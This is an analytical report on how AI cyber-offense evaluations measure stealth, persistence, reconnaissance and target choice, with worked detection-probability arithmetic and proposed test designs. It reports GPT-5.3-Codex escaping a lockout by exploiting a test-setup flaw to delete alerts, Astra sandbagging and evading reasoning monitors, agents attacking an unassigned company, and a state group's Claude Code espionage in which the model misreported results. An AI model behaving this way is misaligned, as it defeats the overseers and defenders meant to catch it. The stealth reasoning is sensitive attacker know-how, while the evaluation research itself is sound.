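If a model recalls the answers to 30% of the puzzles and works out 40% of the rest, it scores 58%. Nobody can tell from the score alone how much is recall, so testers need puzzles that the model can't have seen. Cybench's published results include downward corrections for some older models because of contamination.

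Contamination probably doesn't account for most of the rise in scores. Models scored near zero on Irregular's hardest private challenges until mid-2025, then reached about 60% by late autumn. Irregular attributes the rise to a combination of better reasoning, training data and agent software.

Earlier runs can also contaminate a test. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time by building on progress that a different model had left on the target system. Evaluators can prevent this by resetting the system before every run.

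### Whether puzzle skill came first

The evidence suggests that models became good at puzzles months, rather than years, before they became good at operations. When Cybench scores reached 82% in late 2025, Irregular described models as good at individual technical steps but poor at keeping to a plan over thousands of actions, remembering the state of a network and recovering from a dead end. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April 2026.

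AISI's May 2026 results are the closest to a matched comparison, because one organisation tested the same two models on both narrow tasks and a range. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 nearly always solved narrow tasks that take a human expert up to 12 hours, but Mythos Preview finished the 20-hour range in only 60% of attempts and GPT-5.5 in only 30%. The range is longer than the narrow tasks, and the models had larger token budgets for it, so length may explain some of the difference.

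Whether models solve puzzles before they complete operations also depends on which puzzles and operations are compared. In at least one case, models completed simple operations before they solved hard puzzles. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed most of OpenAI's older range scenarios in 2025, months before any model AISI tested was solving most of AISI's expert CTFs.

Incalmo's results are the hardest to reconcile with using CTF scores to clear a model. Claude Sonnet 4 solved only 35% of Cybench, yet it succeeded in nearly all of MHBench's networks when Incalmo's agents did the technical work. A modest CTF score didn't rule out an attack across many machines. This supports OpenAI's practice of giving a model the best supporting software before treating a low score as reassuring. It isn't evidence that Sonnet 4 was a severe hazard, because the networks contained known flaws and Incalmo failed on the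 live network.

High scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Newer generations of models have done better on both puzzles and operations, so the two sets of scores would look closely related over several years, as would scores for almost any two abilities that improved in that time. Among models of the same period, puzzle scores have been a poor guide to performance in operations. Models with similar or equal CTF scores differed greatly on OpenAI's range, on Zero Energy, and in Fan and colleagues' first penetration tests.

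### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test a dozen models released over two years, running each with the same two kinds of agent software, one simple and one built for long attacks. Each model would attempt private CTFs and cyber ranges with no planted attack route. Researchers would measure how long human experts take on both, so that they could compare a 20-hour puzzle with a 20-hour operation. They could then check whether models regularly solved puzzles before they could finish operations of the same length.

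The researchers would also publish two forecasts before running the operations, one based only on CTF scores and the other only on general programming scores, to test whether CTF scores predict anything that programming scores don't. If the CTF forecast were no more accurate, CTFs would be measuring general progress, and a developer could learn as much from an ordinary coding test.

The experiment would need many more attempts than AISI has usually reported. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that finishes 30% of the time and one that finishes 60% of the time requires about 42 attempts per model. At Zero Energy's median costs, those attempts would cost roughly $7,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $18,000 for GPT-6 Astra, which a large developer or a government institute could afford.

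Repeating the live part would be harder, because a university fixes its security flaws once testers report them. Lin and colleagues propose building replicas of real networks that researchers can run repeatedly. A replica would have to be as cluttered as the original, since Incalmo worked on tidy networks but stalled on an untidy one.

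## Stealth, persistence and covert infrastructure in the tests

Even a cluttered replica of a university network would lack the people who monitor the real one. Most of the tests described so far end when the model retrieves a flag or gets an exploit to work, and the score doesn't reflect how much attention the model attracted. Real attackers often have to stay unnoticed for weeks, keep their access and hide their identity.

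### What hiding achieves for an attacker

Stealth gives an attacker time. Defenders who notice an intruder on the first day can disconnect the affected machines before much has happened, but an intruder who passes for an ordinary employee may read a company's email for months. Persistence lets an attacker keep access through restarts, password changes and laptop replacements, which can shut out an attacker with only one way in even when nobody suspects an attack. It matters most after a partial clean-up, when defenders wrongly believe they have removed the intruder.

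Covert infrastructure protects the attacker's identity, even when the victim knows about the attack. A ransomware gang tells its victims about the attack to get paid, but its members still don't want the police to find them. Arrests, sanctions and retaliation all depend on working out who was responsible, which can take much longer than noticing the attack. The American and British governments took about eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya.

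Infrastructure also determines how many operations one mistake can expose. Suppose a gang runs five operations, and defenders have a 20% chance of discovering each one in a given month. If each operation has its own servers, the gang loses one a month on average. If all five share servers, discovering one may expose the others. In that case, the gang has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of losing all five in a month, for an average loss of 3.4. A CTF has one target and no later operations to protect, so it gives a model no reason to set up separate servers.

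### Why a flag doesn't fit

A flag shows that something happened, but an attacker who stays hidden succeeds by not being detected. A tester therefore has to decide how long to wait before calling the attempt a success, and who should be monitoring during that time. A lack of alerts on an unmonitored network is not evidence of stealth. Even on a monitored network, a tester would need 29 consecutive undetected runs to be 95% confident that defenders catch the model less than 10% of the time.

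The tests are also short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, took 15.4 hours, which is too little time for staff to change passwords or for a company to install monthly updates. Testers can't simply compress the schedule, because attackers avoid notice partly by spreading their activity over a long period.

How hard it is to hide depends on the defender. The same behaviour might go unnoticed at a small firm but set off an alarm at a bank, and it becomes riskier once somebody is suspicious. A stealth score therefore describes a model's performance against a particular set of defenders, whereas a puzzle is about equally hard for every model that attempts it.

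### Which stages the tests cover

The table below compares the 15 tactics in MITRE's catalogue with the usual design of each kind of test. The marks are judgements based on published descriptions, and individual tests vary. "Tested" means success normally requires the skill, and "partly tested" means only some tasks require it or the tasks require only a simplified form.

| Stage | CTFs | Known-vulnerability tests | Cyber ranges | Main gap |
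|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Testers choose the target |
| Resource Development | Untested | Untested | Untested | Testers supply the servers and accounts |
| Initial Access | Partly tested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Nobody to trick |
| Execution | Tested | Tested | Tested | Little |
| Persistence | Untested | Untested | Untested | The run ends at the first success |
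| Privilege Escalation | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | Depends on the task |
| Stealth | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Noise rarely costs anything |
| Defense Impairment | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Few defences to weaken |
| Credential Access | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | Depends on the task |
| Discovery | Partly tested | Untested | Tested | Tidier than a real network |
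| Lateral Movement | Untested | Untested | Tested | Nobody watching the other machines |
| Collection | Partly tested | Partly tested | Tested | A flag often stands in for the data |
| Command and Control | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Nobody tries to trace the channel |
| Exfiltration | Untested | Untested | Partly tested | Nobody monitors what leaves |
| Impact | Untested | Partly tested | Partly tested | Few scenarios end in damage |

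Ranges fill many of the gaps that CTFs leave, but they add the least on stealth, persistence and covert infrastructure. In OpenAI's range, two of the 15 scenarios involve communicating with a machine that the model has already compromised. In the simpler one, the model has to find out which channels the network allows, and all four models in the GPT-5.3-Codex card passed. The harder one has an unreliable connection, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to complete it, through what OpenAI describes as sustained coordination and much guess-and-check.

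This is real progress on Command and Control, but it isn't evidence of covertness, because testers provided the machines and nobody was trying to find out who controlled them. Guess-and-check could also expose an attacker on a monitored network.

AISI's 95 narrow tasks have a similar emphasis. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting flaws. The Decoder adds that the advanced tasks include unpacking disguised malware. In that task, the model has to see through someone else's concealment, which is closer to a defender's job.

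### A prompt set with the opposite gaps

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's 100 prompts for chat assistants did not cover infrastructure building, initial access or lateral movement, but stealth and persistence received more prompts than any other stage. Some prompts counted towards more than one stage.

| Stage | Techniques in the catalogue | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Evasion (the older name) | 457 | 23 |
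| Persistence | 283 | 18 |
| Command and Control | 140 | 7 |
| Reconnaissance | 44 | 3 |
| Resource Development | 47 | 0 |
| Initial Access | 96 | 0 |
| Lateral Movement | 66 | 0 |

Lukošiūtė and Swanda explain that questions about persistence and evasion often depend only on the operating system, so they make sense outside a live attack, whereas questions about initial access depend on the exact target. Convenience therefore shaped their question set as well as the CTFs, even though they were criticising evaluations for being unrealistic.

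The 18 persistence prompts measure knowledge that an attacker could use, which is reasonable to test in a chat assistant. They don't show whether a model can maintain access, because a security analyst could still notice a script that works in the grader's sandbox.

Building infrastructure is the only stage missing from both this prompt set and all three columns of the coverage table. The reasons are partly practical. Acquiring servers and accounts under a false identity means dealing with real companies, and a developer can't let a model deceive them for a test. Testers could simulate those companies, but they would have to decide how suspicious to make them.

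### Results on evasion puzzles

Some testers have designed puzzles specifically to test hiding. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for Google DeepMind, they grouped the results by the skill each puzzle required. One group, operational security, covered avoiding discovery and attribution, and adapting to circumstances.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security | 40% |
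| Malware development | 30% |
| Information gathering and reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

The team suggested that the hiding puzzles were easier for the model because they required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the gap partly reflects typing accuracy. The model solved only 11 of the 50 puzzles, so the 40% is based on a few successes, each of which meant finding a flag within 30 commands. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model might be moderately effective at helping attackers keep access undetected. The puzzles are some evidence that it could help attackers avoid detection, but a 30-command exercise is much weaker evidence that it could help them keep access.

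Irregular, which supplied those puzzles, also tests OpenAI's models on evasion. It describes these challenges as well-scoped tasks with a single objective, in which the model must avoid detection by existing security and monitoring tools. The results below are average success rates.

| Model | Network attack | Finding and exploiting flaws | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 80% | 53% |
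| GPT-5.2-Codex | 68% | 75% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch, was no better at evasion than its two predecessors. GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI also treated as High, scored slightly lower. By September 2026, Astra was solving every attempt in the other two areas, but its evasion score was still about half.

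The flat scores suggest that skill at exploitation doesn't necessarily bring skill at hiding. They don't prove that models have stopped improving at evasion, because a model that averages about 50% might evade detection half the time on every challenge, or always on half of the challenges and never on the rest.

Astra's result is partly of the second kind. It solved 20 of Irregular's 22 short challenges and averaged 100% in the other two areas, so both unsolved challenges must have been in evasion. GPT-5.5 had earlier solved every short challenge at least once, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.5 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. If Irregular used the same challenges for both models, a model of this generation can solve the two that Astra failed.

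### The scenario with active detection

OpenAI's range contains one scenario in which detection affects the outcome. The model has to break into a second machine, learn what the network's monitoring detects and avoid setting it off. If the model triggers too many defences at once, they temporarily lock it out. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the scenario, as did both earlier models that OpenAI tested on it and, a month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

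This failure is fairly informative because one success in 16 trials would have counted as a pass. A model with a 17% chance of success per trial would fail all 16 only about 5% of the time, so GPT-5.3-Codex's true success rate per trial was probably below 17%, at least with the agent software OpenAI used.

But GPT-5.3-Codex did get the flag at first. After it set off enough alerts that the scenario blocked it, it found a mistake in OpenAI's test setup that gave it access to the system storing the alerts, deleted them and took the flag. OpenAI fixed the mistake, and the model kept trying similar approaches without success. OpenAI called this behaviour "realistic but unintended tradecraft".

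Recording the result as a fail is fair, since the scenario was meant to test whether the model could avoid alerts, not erase them. But real companies also make mistakes with their monitoring systems, and an attacker who noticed one would use it. Deleting alerts would have helped much less if an analyst had already read them.

Even this scenario is easier for an attacker than a guarded network. The lockout is temporary, and the model learned that it had set off alerts when it tried to take the flag. Real defenders don't tell intruders they've been detected, and they may watch for a while before acting.

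OpenAI's range and AISI's Zero Energy had no defenders, and in Lin and colleagues' study the university's IT staff allowed actions they would normally have blocked. Attack-and-defence CTFs do include live opponents, but every team knows the others are attacking, so there is little point in hiding that an attack is under way.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed the cyber range in April 2026, alongside CTFs and CVE-Bench. By September, the range was no longer among OpenAI's six automated tests for Astra, the first model at Critical, so Astra's card gives no result on the scenario with active detection. The card's threat model covers whether Astra reduces the effort needed to "sustain an intrusion", but none of the six tests measures this.

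### Consistency as a stand-in for avoiding discovery

OpenAI found three skills in every severe incident it analysed. The third was consistency, which lets an attacker "scale damage and/or avoid discovery". This wording combines two different abilities, since a group that wants to attack a thousand companies needs a method that works nearly every time, while one that wants to stay inside a single company for a year needs a method that nobody notices.

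OpenAI measured both by the success rate on a single attempt at CVE-Bench's web applications, partly because some defences look for large numbers of attempts. This reasoning is sound but limited. A model that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average, which is four at 25% and about 1.1 at 90%, so a consistent model leaves such defences far fewer attempts to detect. The test is also a good measure of whether a model can repeat an attack with little effort, which is the "scale damage" half of the skill.

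The score is the share of attempts that succeed, but a defender sees the individual actions in each attempt. OpenAI notes that tasks like these involve running many commands over a long period. Suppose one model succeeds on 90% of attempts and sends 400 requests each time, while another succeeds on 60% and sends 100. The first model scores higher, but a defender could see four times as many requests per attempt.

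| Model | Success on one attempt | Requests per attempt | Average requests per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 400 | 444 |
| B | 60% | 100 | 167 |

Model A scores much higher on CVE-Bench, but model B sends far fewer requests and would probably be harder to notice. The benchmark also ends once the exploit works, before the model has to hide anything on the compromised system.

The choice of test affected what OpenAI could conclude. Only GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency, but the two models were level on Irregular's evasion challenges, which measure the ability to avoid discovery more directly. If OpenAI had set a demanding threshold for evasion instead, it might have concluded that both models fell short.

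So the substitution made OpenAI more cautious in this case, since a model that was still poor at evasion triggered the safeguards. It could make OpenAI less cautious about a model that hid very well but often failed to exploit web applications, because that model would fall short on "consistency" and the three-test rule would clear it.

The GPT-5.3-Codex card reports the evasion scores and the failed detection scenario, but it would have been clearer to list the two abilities separately and to say that CVE-Bench tests only one of them.

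### How small chances of detection add up

Suppose defenders have a chance d of noticing each action that an attacker takes, independently of the others. The chance that they notice at least one of n actions is

1 − (1 − d)^n

If defenders have a 2% chance of noticing each action (d = 2%), they notice an attack of 100 actions about 87% of the time. The table shows other cases. Gemini's puzzles had a limit of 30 actions, and Irregular allowed GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns per challenge.

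| Number of actions | 0.1% chance each | 0.5% chance each | 2% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 14% | 45% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |

An attacker who wants to keep the total risk over 100 actions below 10% needs a risk of about one in a thousand per action. A puzzle scored only on the final result can't show whether a model meets this demanding standard.

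A best-of-many score makes matters worse because it doesn't penalize failed attempts. A model that succeeds on 10% of its attempts has a best-of-12 score of 72%. But if each attempt takes 100 actions, each action has a 2% chance of detection, and detection ends the attack, the model has only a 1.3% chance of succeeding on a single attempt. This is 10% multiplied by the 13% chance that nobody notices any of the 100 actions. Allowing up to 12 attempts on the same network raises the chance of success only to 1.5%.

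The extra eleven attempts raise the test score sevenfold but barely help an attacker who can't practise on a private copy.

In practice, some actions are riskier than others. If 97 of the 100 actions were invisible and the other three each had a 50% chance of detection, defenders would notice the attack 87.5% of the time, about as often as if every action carried a 2% risk. But a model that learned to avoid those three actions would avoid detection entirely. Defenders also ignore many alerts. If they acted on only one in five of the things they noticed, the effective risk per action would fall from 2% to 0.4%, and they would stop the 100-action attack about a third of the time.

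These uncertainties make it hard to turn the number of actions into a stealth score. They are also a reason to measure detection directly.

### What a valid stealth test would need

A valid test would need defenders who use ordinary monitoring tools, can investigate and can shut the model out. They shouldn't know whether or when an attack will happen. The network would also need simulated employees doing normal work, so that the model can blend in and the defenders have to distinguish its activity from the employees'.

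A test of stealth would need periods with no attack. Suppose the defenders raise the alarm in 12 of 20 weeks with an attack and in 8 of 20 weeks without one. Their detection rate is 60%, but they raise the alarm 40% of the time even without an attack, so most of that 60% may have little to do with the model.

The tester could then record how long the model went unnoticed and how much of its goal it achieved in that time. In a test of persistence, the defenders would restart machines and clean up what they had found, and the tester would check whether the model still had access. In a test of covert infrastructure, the model would set up its own servers and accounts in a simulated market, and a second team would try to work out which operations belonged to the same attacker. Professional human attackers would need to face the same defenders so that the tester could judge whether a three-week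 stay was impressive.

OpenAI has already run tests of evasion in a different setting. It instructed Astra to evade monitors that read the model's reasoning, and found that Astra could deliberately underperform undetected and could sometimes get past the monitors during certain sabotage tasks. Hiding intentions from a developer is a different skill from hiding on a company's network, but the experiments show that testers can use a detector's failures to score a model.

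A live version on a network would be expensive. If four analysts defended the network for ten working days per run, at an invented rate of $1,000 a day each, one run would cost $40,000 in staff time. The 42 runs per model needed to tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one would cost about $1.7 million, while the same number of runs on Zero Energy would cost GPT-6.2 Astra's testers about $7,000. A single team would need more than a year and a half to work through 42 two-week runs and would learn how the model behaves along the way, so the tester would have to hire several teams.

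Some partial measures would take fewer resources than a live test. Developers could add ordinary monitoring to their existing ranges and publish how many alerts each successful run caused and when the first one occurred. This would take little work beyond the setup. Several analysts could also review the same recordings, which would mix attacks with quiet periods. Recorded defenders can't react, so this would reveal little about whether a model could keep its access through a clean-up. Developers could reserve the live test for models that do well on the recordings, and report persistence as untested until they run it.

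## Reconnaissance, target choice and campaign planning in the tests

Even in a live test with defenders on duty, the tester would start by telling the model which company to attack. Real attackers have to decide for themselves what they want, which organisation could supply it, what to learn about that organisation first, when to act and when to stop. In a campaign, they also decide how several operations will serve one purpose.

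### Choosing a victim

These decisions matter much more to some attackers than to others. An opportunistic gang that tries leaked passwords at 1,000 companies and gets into 2% of them has 20 victims and doesn't care which ones. A spy who wants one ministry's negotiating position has only a 2% chance of getting it that way, and access to other organisations is no substitute. The spy has to study the ministry's staff, its suppliers and the systems it relies on.

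The SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020 shows how selective such attackers can be. The attackers, whom the American government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to a network-management product. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but by the government's count the attackers went on to exploit only about 100 companies and nine federal agencies.

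Attackers must also decide when to stop. Suppose the gang that stole the ferry-engine drawings could read the company's email for another week. The email is worth $20,000 to the gang, but there is a 10% chance that defenders will discover the break-in and the gang will lose $300,000 worth of servers and tools. The expected loss of $30,000 exceeds the value of the email, so the gang should leave. A CTF doesn't test this decision because it ends when the player finds the flag.

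### What the tester decides in advance

The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators give a model a specific objective, such as capturing a flag, whereas real attackers work under ambiguous conditions. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, gave Gemini an attacker's goal, details of the environment and instructions for its tools in every puzzle. They listed "target selection and impact maximization" among the bottlenecks of zero-day attacks, but choosing a target was not among the four skills for which they reported results.

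The tester also reveals, just by setting the puzzle, that it has a solution. Suppose a flaw could be in any of ten places, and a player has searched nine without success. In a CTF, the flaw must be in the tenth. If there was only a 50% chance that the system had a flaw at all, the chance that it is in the tenth place is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 9%

The CTF player should keep working on the same target, but a real attacker might do better to move on to another company. A model that does well on CTFs because it never gives up could therefore waste a lot of time in a real operation.

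| Test | Target and objective | Route | Does a solution exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | Tester chooses | Designer plans it, model finds it | Yes |
| Cyber range | Tester chooses | Model plans it | Usually |
| CyScenarioBench | Tester chooses | Model chooses among branches | Yes |
| FrontierCyber | Tester chooses | Model finds its own | Nobody knows beforehand |
| Real campaign | Attacker chooses | Attacker plans it | Nobody knows beforehand |

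The newer tests let the model decide more of how to reach the objective, and FrontierCyber also drops the guarantee that a solution exists. In all of them, the tester still chooses the target and the objective.

### Reconnaissance with a known target

Reconnaissance is the easiest of these skills to test, because a tester can hide a piece of information and check whether the model finds it. In 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly failed reconnaissance puzzles that covered searching public sources, deciding which findings mattered and mapping networks. The puzzles tested whether it could learn about a target that somebody else had chosen.

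Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a system for scoring how hard such tasks would be for a person. One of its reconnaissance scales measures how widely the solver has to search. A task scores 0 if it supplies the exact address and service to attack, as many CTFs do. At 3, the solver consults a few related sources and knows roughly what to look for. At 7, each discovery opens up new places to search, so the solver can't plan the whole search in advance. At 10, the target actively works against reconnaissance. Even at 10, the solver knows whom to investigate.

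Newer models seem much better at deciding where to look for vulnerabilities. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Irregular asked GPT-5.6 Sol to run code outside a sandbox. The model read the change history of the sandbox's source code and noticed a fix merged 55 minutes before the test began. It guessed that the fix closed a security hole still present in the installed version, and it had a working exploit within five hours of the merge. The fix reached users in the next release, four days later.

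Choosing that lead took good judgment, and Irregular concluded that Sol is competent at reconnaissance. But the model had only one product to study and a definite goal, so it did not have to consider whether breaking out of that sandbox was worth the time.

### Planning a route

In its cyber range, OpenAI gives the model only an abstract objective, which leaves some room for planning. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to recover a password by finding a weakness in a web server's encryption. It noticed that the same machine was sending out system logs and got the password from those instead. When OpenAI closed that route, the model found the intended one. The model could evidently choose between routes to an objective that OpenAI had set.

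CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of long scenarios, tests this kind of planning more directly. Irregular takes the decisions and constraints that attackers faced in a real incident and arranges them as an attack tree, a diagram in which each branch is a possible course of action with its own preconditions. It then builds a new network around the tree, so a model can't rely on a published solution. The networks contain monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, and some scenarios include simulated employees who vary in how easily they can be fooled.

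Irregular looks at four things in particular:

- orchestration, or combining many techniques and pieces of information in a sensible order
- choosing the right branch when several are open
- keeping to the scenario's constraints
- recovering when the network is no longer in the state the model expected

The benchmark records mistakes such as pursuing a dead end or attempting something the current state of the network makes impossible. Irregular divides its tests into task, path and campaign levels, but the campaign level simulates one complete attack with several possible routes. The model doesn't have to choose the next operation or decide whether a second victim would serve the purpose better.

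GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the scenarios in February 2026. In April, according to Irregular, GPT-5.5 solved more than GPT-5.4 at a lower cost per success. GPT-5.6 Sol later solved 7 of 11, including one that GPT-5.5 had not, and GPT-6 Astra also solved most of them. OpenAI did not report how many scenarios GPT-5.3-Codex attempted, so changes to the benchmark may explain part of the rise.

Sol succeeded on 28% of its attempts. If it made the same number of attempts at each scenario and never solved the other four, its success rate on the seven it solved was about 44%. An attacker with one chance would therefore fail more often than not, even on scenarios the model was able to solve. Irregular found that Sol performed worse when a task required consistent reasoning over a long period or quick decisions, and judged the model unreliable at running many types of operation by itself.

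### How much planning counts in a difficulty score

SOLVE+ treats planning and orchestration as one of six capabilities, alongside finding flaws, writing exploits, reconnaissance, operational security and social engineering (manipulating people). Irregular scores most of these separately for each step of a scenario and combines them so that the hardest one dominates. Planning gets a single score for the whole scenario, and Irregular adds one-fifth of it to the combined score for the steps, S:

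SOLVE+ = planning / 5 + S

A planning score of 10 therefore adds two points. Irregular considered counting planning in the same way as the other capabilities, which would have given

ln(e^planning + e^S − 1)

The choice makes a large difference when a scenario's steps are easy but its planning is hard. The first row below comes from Irregular's worked example, and the other two are invented.

| Scenario | Steps (S) | Planning | SOLVE+ score | Score if planning counted like the rest |
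|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's espionage example | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Easy steps, expert planning | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.8 | 9.0 |
| Hard steps, simple planning | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 |

The second scenario would rate medium under SOLVE+ and at the top of the scale under the alternative. Irregular says two points is its best estimate from its own data, and the method is an early version open to comment. The estimate may be right for the scenarios Irregular has scored so far, but their designers had already chosen the target, and choosing a target is the part of planning most likely to be hard when the steps are easy.

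Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise that MITRE based on the methods of APT29, the group blamed for SolarWinds. The attacker sends malware to many people and quickly takes whatever it can reach. It then decides whether a victim is worth more effort, and if so, switches to quieter tools and tries to keep its access. That decision is close to the one that mattered in the SolarWinds campaign. But the exercise's script always continues to the second phase, so a model following it would never have to reject a worthless victim.

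### Planning in the thresholds

At the Low level of Microsoft's cyber scale, the model helps people gather public information about cyber threats but "cannot meaningfully plan or execute a cyberattack". At Medium, it helps a low-skilled person with simple phishing or impersonation by partly automating separate tasks, such as "generic target identification and planning (but not execution)". One of the two conditions for Critical is that the model enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute "novel and effective strategies" against hardened targets.

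The operations route to OpenAI's Critical threshold also requires the model to both devise and carry out a novel attack. Both companies therefore treat planning as severe only when the plan is original and the model, or an expert using it, can carry it out. A model that excelled at choosing targets for a competent human team but left the hacking to them would not clearly meet either company's wording.

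The Frontier Model Forum appears to give planning more weight. It lists help with attack planning among the capabilities that may strongly indicate that a model has reached a threshold, provided the model is significantly better than other available resources. Its examples are gathering public information about cyber threats and collecting information on particular targets. Microsoft describes almost the same activity as the first example at its Low level. The two positions may be compatible, because an ordinary summary of public information would offer little that a search engine doesn't, and so wouldn't meet the Forum's condition.

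### Less dangerous, or cheap to assist?

Microsoft may rate generic planning as Medium because it does little harm, or because attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. The wording suggests mainly the second reason, since "generic" and "low-skilled" describe help a beginner can already find online, such as a list of companies in an industry and their managers' names. Under a threshold based on uplift, that help deserves a low rating even if the planning it supports is essential to the attack.

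Planning can be hard to do well even when it is easy to assist at this level. In the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, reconnaissance was one of the two most common bottlenecks in very damaging attacks, even for a Google specialist. The survey probably left out much of the effort that strategy takes, because experts estimated what it would take to repeat historical attacks. They received a detailed description of what the attacker did and achieved at every stage, so they did not have to choose a victim or an aim.

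Good target choice can also multiply the harm from a given exploit. In an invented example, an exploit works on 1,000 organisations. Disrupting five of them would cost society $1 billion each, and disrupting any of the others would cost $1 million. An attacker who has time for ten and picks at random would do about $60 million of damage on average. One who identifies the five and hits them first would do about $5 billion, over 80 times as much. In practice the most valuable targets are often easy to name and hard to break into, but the example still shows why a low rating for generic help shouldn't be applied to expert help with choosing targets.

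### Does planning come with general ability?

One view is that developers needn't test campaign planning separately because it will improve along with a model's other abilities. Planning requires breaking a goal into parts, tracking dependencies and abandoning approaches that aren't working, all of which a model can learn from long programming tasks.

CyScenarioBench gives this view some support. Between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol, average scores on Irregular's short challenges rose in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, and stayed about the same in evasion, while the number of long scenarios solved rose from none to seven. The models seem to have become better at combining skills. But small gains in reliability at each step also add up over a long attack, so the rise doesn't prove that the models became better planners.

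The opposing view is that strategic judgment depends on things a model doesn't have. A spy service chooses targets using secret reports, knowledge of what its allies already know and a sense of how much retaliation its government will accept. This is partly why Smeets counts analysts and lawyers among the people a cyber force needs. Strategic judgment is also harder to train. A developer can reward a model thousands of times for finding flags because the results come back quickly, but it may take a year to learn whether a service chose the right ministry, and the service is unlikely to publish the result.

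A government could give a model both the aims and the secret reports it lacks, so missing information is a weak reason for thinking that a model couldn't help one. It may still limit a model working alone or for a criminal gang. The argument about slow feedback is stronger, because more documents wouldn't solve that problem. On present evidence, general progress probably does bring the ability to plan a route through a network, but nobody has tested target choice well enough to say the same about it.

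### A test of target choice

A tester could settle much of this without any hacking. The model would receive an aim, a budget and a file on a fictional country with 200 organisations, but no target. It would decide whom to investigate, whom to attack, in what order and when to stop. A simulator would use fixed probabilities, hidden from the model, to determine whether each operation succeeded and whether defenders noticed, so skill at exploits wouldn't affect the result. In some versions of the country, no organisation would be worth attacking, and the right decision would be to do nothing.

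Because the tester knows what every organisation is worth, the score can compare the model's result with random choice and with the best possible plan:

score = (model − random) / (best − random)

If random choices earn 10 points, the best plan earns 100 and the model earns 60, the model scores 56%. Experienced human planners would play the same countries as the models, and both groups would play some with a secret intelligence briefing and some without. The models would also take planning tests of similar length unrelated to hacking, such as running a simulated relief effort.

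| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Models that plan relief efforts well also choose targets well | General skill brings planning with it |
| Models match the human planners only when they have the briefing | Models can judge targets but lack information |
| Models plan relief efforts well but trail the human planners even with the briefing | Strategic judgment is a separate skill |

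The designers would need many fictional countries, since a model could do well in one by luck. The hardest part would be deciding how valuable each organisation is as a target. If the valuable ones were obvious, the test would measure reading comprehension, and if they were too obscure, even good planners would have to guess. Former intelligence analysts could write the files and their colleagues could try them first, which would show whether experienced people agree on what makes a good target.

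## What attacks carried out with AI show about the untested skills

A test that uses a fictional country could show whether a model chooses targets well, but not whether attackers need it to. Real attacks are better evidence of whether they do. In 2025, a state-backed group picked its own targets and left most of the hacking to a model. In 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a company that nobody had told them to attack.

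### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

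Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

| Part of the campaign | What the model did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing organisations | Very little | Chose them |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems at once | Very little |
| Exploitation | Found flaws and wrote exploits | Approved the attack |
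| Moving through a network | Worked out what the stolen credentials gave access to | Authorised their use |
| Taking data | Sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping access | Set up lasting access in at least one case | Apparently passed the access to other teams |

The percentage is a poor measure of how much the people mattered. In one example of data theft, the model worked for two to six hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to steal. People also chose which organisations to attack, a choice that CTFs and cyber ranges leave out.

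The model also made mistakes that would have been harmless in a CTF, where a made-up flag scores zero and carries no penalty. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a discovery. GTG-1002 had no automatic grader, so its operators had to verify the model's results. Because CTFs are graded automatically, they don't test whether a model can tell if its attack has worked. Anthropic considers the model's unreliable reporting an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

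Anthropic, which supplied the model, noticed the campaign because the activity went on for so long. At its peak, the model made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic doesn't report whether any victim noticed the intruders without help. Puzzles and ranges don't include a model supplier as a defender, and an attacker running an open-weight model on its own machines wouldn't face one.

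### Doubts about Anthropic's account

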